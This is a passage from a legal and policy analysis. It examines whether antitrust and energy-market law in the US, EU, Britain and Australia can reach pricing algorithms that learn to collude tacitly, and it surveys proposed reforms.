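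California amended its competition law in 2025 to cover common pricing algorithms, which the statute defines as methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. Since January 2026, it has been illegal to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce another business into adopting the price it recommends. The amendment also reduces what plaintiffs must allege to start a case. The definition is not limited to confidential data, so an autobidder that reads published bids could meet it. If three companies each built their own program, those programs would not meet it, because no two companies would be using the same one.

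#### What the energy regulator can do

The Federal Power Act requires wholesale power prices to be "just and reasonable". FERC lets a company sell at market prices only if it lacks market power or has taken steps to limit it. FERC uses two screens for market power. A seller fails the first if it is pivotal, and the second if its market share is 20% or more. Each generator in the hypothetical would pass the first and fail the second.

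In practice, FERC might never learn of the failed screen. Since 2019 it has excused most sellers in organised auctions from filing the screens, because it relies on the grid operators to monitor and correct bids. Operators often correct bids only when a power line is full, and no line is full in the hypothetical.

FERC can also find that a price has become unjust and order a change without showing that anyone is at fault. This is probably the best way to deal with the three generators under American law. But it mostly protects future buyers, because refunds generally can't cover the period before a complaint or the start of FERC's own investigation. Buyers would also struggle to recover the money in court, because the filed-rate doctrine generally bars damages over prices the regulator has authority over. Courts have applied the doctrine to market prices as well as fixed tariffs.

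FERC's rule against market manipulation carries heavy penalties, but it applies only to fraud committed intentionally or recklessly. A company that openly offers power at €100 and delivers it at that price has not deceived anyone.

In New York, an antitrust case against a bidder depended on a financial contract. KeySpan, the largest seller in New York City's auction for generating capacity, expected new plants to push down the price. In 2006 it signed a contract with Morgan Stanley that paid it more when the auction price was high. Morgan Stanley offset its position through a matching contract with KeySpan's largest rival. KeySpan then profited from its rival's sales as well as its own, and it kept bidding at its cap. FERC's staff found no manipulation, but the Justice Department challenged the financial contract as an agreement in restraint of trade, and KeySpan paid $12 million to settle.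 If a program had learned to bid the same way without that contract, the department would have had no agreement to challenge.

### European Union

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. This is broader than the American rule, but the EU's Court of Justice still requires direct or indirect contact between the firms, and it allows them to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the court ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Independent learning is another explanation, and the firms' training records would help them prove it.

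In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission treats a pricing algorithm much like an employee, so a firm is responsible for what its algorithm does. The generators therefore can't blame their software. But they had no contact with each other, and three employees who each watched public prices and bid €100 without such contact would not have broken Article 101 either.

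The *Eturas* case of 2016 comes closest to filling the gap. The administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agents sent them a message announcing a limit on discounts. The court held that agents who knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it. By analogy, a company that discovers its program is colluding and leaves it running has also acquiesced. The analogy is imperfect because the agents had received a proposal, while the generators have seen only each other's bids. A program that learned to mark its bids so that rivals could recognise them, as Alberta's market monitor accused some firms of doing, would come closer to unlawful collusion.

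#### Dominance without an agreement

Article 102 prohibits one or more firms from abusing a dominant position, and needs no agreement. Several firms can be dominant together. The EU's General Court set out three conditions in the *Airtours* merger case of 2002:

- Each firm can see well enough what the others are doing.
- Each has a reason not to depart from the common policy, because the others would retaliate.
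- Outside competitors and customers cannot undermine it.

The three generators meet these conditions, which are close to the conditions for tacit collusion in repeated-game theory. They can observe or infer each other's bids, their programs punish undercutting, and buyers have no other suppliers.

Dominance itself is legal, so the Commission would also have to show an abuse, most obviously excessive pricing. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice asked whether a price bears a reasonable relation to the product's economic value, which involves comparing the price with cost. A price of €100, five times cost, looks excessive. But power plants often have to earn back their construction costs in a limited number of hours, so a high price in some hours is weak evidence of abuse. The Commission has brought few excessive-pricing cases. Its September 2026 guidelines on Article 102 concern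 exclusionary abuse (shutting rivals out), whereas the generators are exploiting buyers.

The Commission has used the idea of collective dominance in electricity. In 2008 it took the preliminary view that E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall were jointly dominant in the German wholesale market, and it suspected E.ON of withholding capacity to raise prices. E.ON agreed to sell about 5,000 MW of plants, and the case ended without a finding that it had broken the law. No court tested the theory, but the case shows that a large remedy is possible without a cartel.

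#### REMIT

The regulation on wholesale energy market integrity and transparency (REMIT) may cover more conduct than either article. Its definition of market manipulation includes securing the price of a wholesale energy product "at an artificial level", which one company can do alone. Under ACER's guidance, a generator may be manipulating the market if it offers available capacity at prices that do not reflect its marginal cost, which includes the value of selling later. On that view, an authority could bring a separate case against each of the three generators without showing how their bids were linked.

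The regulation is hard to apply because it gives no formula for deciding when a price is "artificial". An authority could argue that any price far above the one-shot equilibrium is artificial. If it used marginal cost as the benchmark instead, it would also condemn prices that result from ordinary market power, such as the €100 price when two generators face 100 MW of demand. Companies can also defend their bids by showing legitimate reasons for them.

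Since a 2024 amendment, REMIT has also put specific duties on algorithmic traders. They must:

- notify their national regulator and ACER that they trade this way
- keep controls that prevent faulty orders and stop the system from being used to break REMIT
- keep records for five years
- describe their strategies, limits and controls if the national regulator asks

These duties don't outlaw collusion by independent learners, but they would tell an investigator which companies use programs and what limits they set.

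The EU has no general power to fix a market in which nobody has broken the law. According to Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business*, the Commission once named tacit collusion through algorithms as a possible target for such a power. The EU then adopted the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, but did not create the general power. Germany gave its competition authority such a power in 2023.

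### Great Britain

British competition law resembles the EU's. Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 covers agreements and concerted practices, and Chapter II covers abuse of dominance. Following the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, the Competition and Markets Authority distinguishes four ways algorithms can be involved in collusion. Rivals may use software to carry out an agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a case the authority decided in 2016. They may exchange confidential information through a common provider. They may separately use programs that react predictably to each other, or their programs may learn to coordinate by themselves.

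The CMA calls the first unambiguously illegal and says the second can also be illegal. Its current enforcement concerns the exchange of information. It opened its first substantial case of this type, about hotels, on 2 March 2026, according to *Practical Tips for Businesses*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Chapter I applies to programs that merely react predictably only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. The CMA describes the possibility that programs learn to coordinate but does not state that Chapter I applies to them.

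#### Market investigations

Britain's main advantage is the market investigation, in which the CMA can examine a whole market, decide that some feature of it harms competition, and order changes. The CMA points out that it can do this without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding, or whether any understanding was tacit or explicit.

The CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power against tacit coordination in 2014. It found that the three largest cement producers in Britain were coordinating, without finding that they had a cartel agreement. It required one of them to sell a cement plant, delayed the publication of production and sales data, and restricted the letters in which suppliers announced price rises. The CMA could likewise make one of the three generators sell capacity, or require changes to how their programs learn.

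A market investigation imposes no fines and returns no money to buyers. It is also slow. The investigation into British energy markets that began in 2014 took two years. In that time, buyers in the hypothetical would have overpaid by €70 million.

The government has proposed changing this power by replacing market studies and market investigations with a single-phase review, according to the *Annual report on concurrency for 2026*. Regulators such as Ofgem, which oversees Britain's gas and electricity markets, could then recommend a review but could no longer refer a market for investigation themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects to a plan to abolish the independent panel that decides such cases, unless firms gain a fuller right of appeal. It argues that one institution would otherwise investigate, prosecute and judge. This concern is especially serious because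 the power can be used to break up companies that have done nothing illegal.

#### Ofgem's guidance

Ofgem can also enforce competition law in the energy sector. It warns in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) that AI may breach Chapter I if its "effect" is to fix bids, prices or margins, or to exchange commercially sensitive information. Read literally, this would cover the three generators, because their programs have that effect. But guidance can't remove the statute's requirement of an agreement or concerted practice, and Ofgem states that the law prevails where they conflict.

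The guidance matters more in practice as a description of what a careful company should do. Companies should keep an audit trail showing that they have checked their AI for breaches of competition law, and be able to explain how they reduced the risk. They remain responsible for software they buy, and even IT managers can be personally liable. This is demanding because, according to Ofgem itself, AI systems can be neither fully tested nor completely explained. A generator could test its own program thoroughly and still miss collusion, since trained programs may collude only with the rivals they learned against.

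Fines for breaching competition law can reach 10% of a company's global turnover, and courts can disqualify directors for up to 15 years. The maximum fine might not deter a company with no other business. Each generator in the hypothetical has a turnover of about €14.6 million a year, so the largest possible fine would be about €1.5 million, compared with almost €12 million in extra profit each year. Damages claims could add to the fine, and most real power companies have much larger turnovers, so their maximum fines would be higher.

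Ofgem has other tools that don't require an agreement between firms. One licence condition bars generators from obtaining excessive benefits when a transmission line is full. SSE agreed to pay £9.78 million in 2023 after Ofgem found that it had charged too much to reduce output at its Foyers hydro plant. The condition covers high prices directly, but only at transmission bottlenecks. Britain also kept REMIT after leaving the EU, but it doesn't have the EU's later duties for algorithmic traders. Ofgem's best-known REMIT penalty, £37 million from InterGen in 2020, was for misleading signals about how much the company planned to generate. The hypothetical involves no misleading signals, so Ofgem would have to rely on the less tested argument that the price itself was artificial.

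#### Is the existing law enough?

In its May 2026 guidance, Ofgem considers the existing framework appropriate for AI but leaves room to change its approach. Four months later the government published *AI deployment in electricity networks*, a review by its AI Champion for Clean Energy, Lucy Yu. According to 凤凰网's *英国拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying a Bloomberg report, Yu warns of "tacit algorithmic collusion", in which separate AI agents adopt the same anticompetitive behaviour without contact or intent. Such behaviour would be hard to detect and almost impossible to punish under current competition law. Yu reportedly wants the CMA and Ofgem to build the capacity to monitor algorithms before the problem appears. This account is second-hand, and the review's official summary lists governance for increasing autonomy among its four areas of recommendation but does not mention collusion.

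The two positions are partly compatible. Ofgem's powers may be adequate for most uses of AI in energy and still miss this one.

The government has not yet decided what to do. In its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero promises a strategy that will respond to the review and may propose legislation. It asks how anyone could be held accountable if, for example, hundreds of agents responding to the same signal together caused a local price anomaly. The department asked for evidence by 6 November 2026. In *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, Ofgem is consulting on guidance about AI assurance, which means checking that a system works as it should.

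### Australia

Chan, a lawyer who had worked as an economist at Australia's competition regulator, examined a nearly identical hypothetical. Australian law prohibits price-fixing agreements, concerted practices (since 2017) and the misuse of market power. Chan concludes that none of these prohibitions adequately covers programs that collude tacitly or learn to collude. Courts have relied on communication to prove that firms acted together, and they have read the rule on market power as aimed at firms acting alone. Neither approach covers the three generators, because they did not communicate or act alone in the relevant sense.

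Two sets of energy rules might fill the gap, but both require some kind of dishonesty or improper purpose. A 2019 law, originally due to expire after 2025, prohibited generators from bidding fraudulently, dishonestly, in bad faith or in order to distort prices. In serious cases a court could order a company to sell assets. An authority would have to show that a company intended to distort prices when it told its program to maximise profit. That would be easier if managers had noticed how the program was keeping prices up and left it running.

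The market's own rules prohibit false or misleading bids, including any that the generator does not genuinely intend to honour. The AEMC introduced this test after the AER lost a case in 2011 against Stanwell, a Queensland generator, under an older rule that required bids to be made in good faith. The newer test makes it easier to act against a generator that offers cheap power and withdraws the offer at the last moment. It does not prohibit a program's offer of power at €100 if the generator intends to honour it.

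Regulators have begun to consider AI trading more directly, though the AER's bulletin on automated bidding is not binding and its revised guideline on rebidding is delayed. In another consultation, whose discussion paper raises the growth of AI trading, Tesla asks policymakers to wait and see how the AER's existing work develops before changing the rules further. It adds that ownership in the market is becoming more diverse and that gas plants bid similarly to batteries. Tesla sells the bidding software used for the largest share of Australia's battery capacity, so it has an interest in waiting. Its argument still has some force while the only evidence of harm is one estimate of about A$5.5 million a year.

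The table applies each country's law to the three generators. The entries are judgements, since no court has decided such a case.

| | Cartel rules | Rules on dominant firms | Energy-market rules | Powers that need no breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No agreement | No single monopolist | Manipulation requires fraud | FERC can change unjust prices, mostly for the future |
| European Union | No contact between the firms | Possible, through collective dominance and excessive pricing | Possible, if €100 is an "artificial" price | None at EU level |
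| Great Britain | No contact between the firms | Possible, as in the EU | Possible, as in the EU | Market investigation |
| Australia | No communication | Aimed at firms acting alone | Bids must be false, dishonest or meant to distort prices | No equivalent of a market investigation |

### Proposals to extend the law

#### Changing what counts as collusion

The most direct reform is to drop the requirement of communication. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 2013 that liability should depend on whether firms succeeded in coordinating their prices, however they did it. Buyers lose the same amount whether or not the firms communicate, and a rule that requires communication mostly catches firms that are bad at colluding silently. Chan builds on Kaplow's work and on *Eturas* to propose a new definition of "concerted practice" that would cover tacit collusion and collusion that programs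 learn by themselves. Adopting this definition would probably require new legislation.

The main objection is that such a rule could punish lawful parallel conduct. For example, three batteries with separate programs may all save energy for the same windless evening. To distinguish this from collusion, a court would have to estimate costs, the value of stored energy and the one-shot equilibrium. Companies would face an even harder task, because they would need to know in advance which bids were legal.

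#### Banning certain kinds of program

In 2018 Harrington proposed a prohibition that would not require proof of an agreement. Harrington argues that courts focus on communication because nobody can observe an understanding that exists only in managers' heads. A program's rule for choosing prices can be inspected, so the law could prohibit particular types of pricing rule, regardless of who uses them or what price results.

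To decide which types to prohibit, Harrington suggests three steps:

1. Let learning programs compete in simulated markets until some pairs have settled on high prices and others on competitive ones.
2. Look for properties that the collusive programs have and the competitive ones lack.
3. Test what happens to prices and efficiency when programs with those properties are banned.

The third step matters because too broad a ban would prohibit competition. A generator that answers a rival's bid of €70 with €69 is competing, while one that answers with €70 and then returns to €100 as soon as its rival does may be enforcing a cartel price. A ban on "cutting the bid after a rival does" would prohibit both, so the prohibited property has to include the return to a high price.

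Even a well-drafted ban may fail, because some programs keep prices high without seeing their rivals' prices or threatening their rivals. A property that identifies collusion between simple tabular programs may also have no clear equivalent in a neural network, where an inspector can't read the bidding rule directly.

#### Duties to notify and test

Chan's other two proposals are less intrusive. Under the first, companies would notify a regulator when they use bidding algorithms. Australian firms can already notify a regulator of some conduct that competition law would otherwise prohibit, such as fixing the prices at which retailers resell their goods. Under the second, the market operator would publish less about individual bids. Chan argues that any reform must prevent harm without substantially sacrificing the benefits of algorithms, and must balance the law's reach against businesses'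 need for certainty.

Requiring generators to notify the regulator of their bidding algorithms costs little, prohibits nothing and helps the regulator identify which bidders to examine. REMIT already imposes similar duties on algorithmic traders in the EU. But a notification form would probably describe each of the three generators' programs as an independent profit-maximiser, which is accurate but doesn't show how the programs behave together.

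Testing would reveal more, and regulators could require a company to test its program before using it or to submit it to a sandbox. Ofgem has proposed a sandbox for AI systems in energy, though not specifically to look for collusion. But a company cannot test its program against its rivals' programs without having them, so the regulator would have to do some of the testing itself, and could demand copies from all three generators. Companies might object that this exposes trade secrets and discourages them from developing better software.

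#### Liability for foreseeable outcomes

A fourth approach would hold a company liable if it knew, or should have known, that its program was keeping prices high by punishing rivals. This resembles negligence law and does not require intent to collude. The audit trail that Ofgem recommends would also matter legally, because a company without one would find it harder to show that it had taken care.

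Suppose a trader at one of the three generators notices after three months that the program always cuts its bid after a rival does and then returns to €100. If the company leaves the program running, the case for liability is fairly strong. The case for the first three months is weak, because simulation results conflict on which programs collude and no field study has found independent learners colluding in a power market. The standard of care could rise as evidence accumulates, but companies would have little warning when it did.

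It might also reward ignorance, because if liability depends on what a company actually knew, the company is safest not checking. A rule based on what it *should* have known avoids this, but the authority must then specify which checks are enough. It could start with some the CMA already suggests, such as auditing input data and building in explicit constraints against collusion.

#### Whether to act now

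Some experts think reform is premature. Chan cites the economist Ulrich Schwalbe, who argued in 2018 that widespread collusion between algorithms is unlikely without communication and would be limited to markets with particular features. Rod Sims, who then chaired Australia's competition regulator, said "let's wait and see" in 2017. Chan replies that Australia's electricity market has the features Schwalbe listed. Electricity worth A$18.6 billion was also traded there in 2019, so even a small percentage increase in price would be expensive.

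Under a broad rule, some of the small companies that rely on autobidders would also stop bidding if they faced large fines for outcomes they could neither predict nor test for. That would leave more of the bidding to the established generators, which can afford lawyers and already have more market power.

The case for a new rule is stronger in energy law than in general competition law. Turner feared that a ban on tacit collusion would turn courts into price regulators. Electricity regulators already cap prices, estimate plants' costs and correct bids at bottlenecks. They also hold the bids needed to tell whether a seller gave up profit by not undercutting. A regulator could use this authority to order the three generators to change their programs as soon as it found the pattern, without first proving that anyone was to blame. It could reserve fines for companies that ignored the order or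 hid what their programs were doing.
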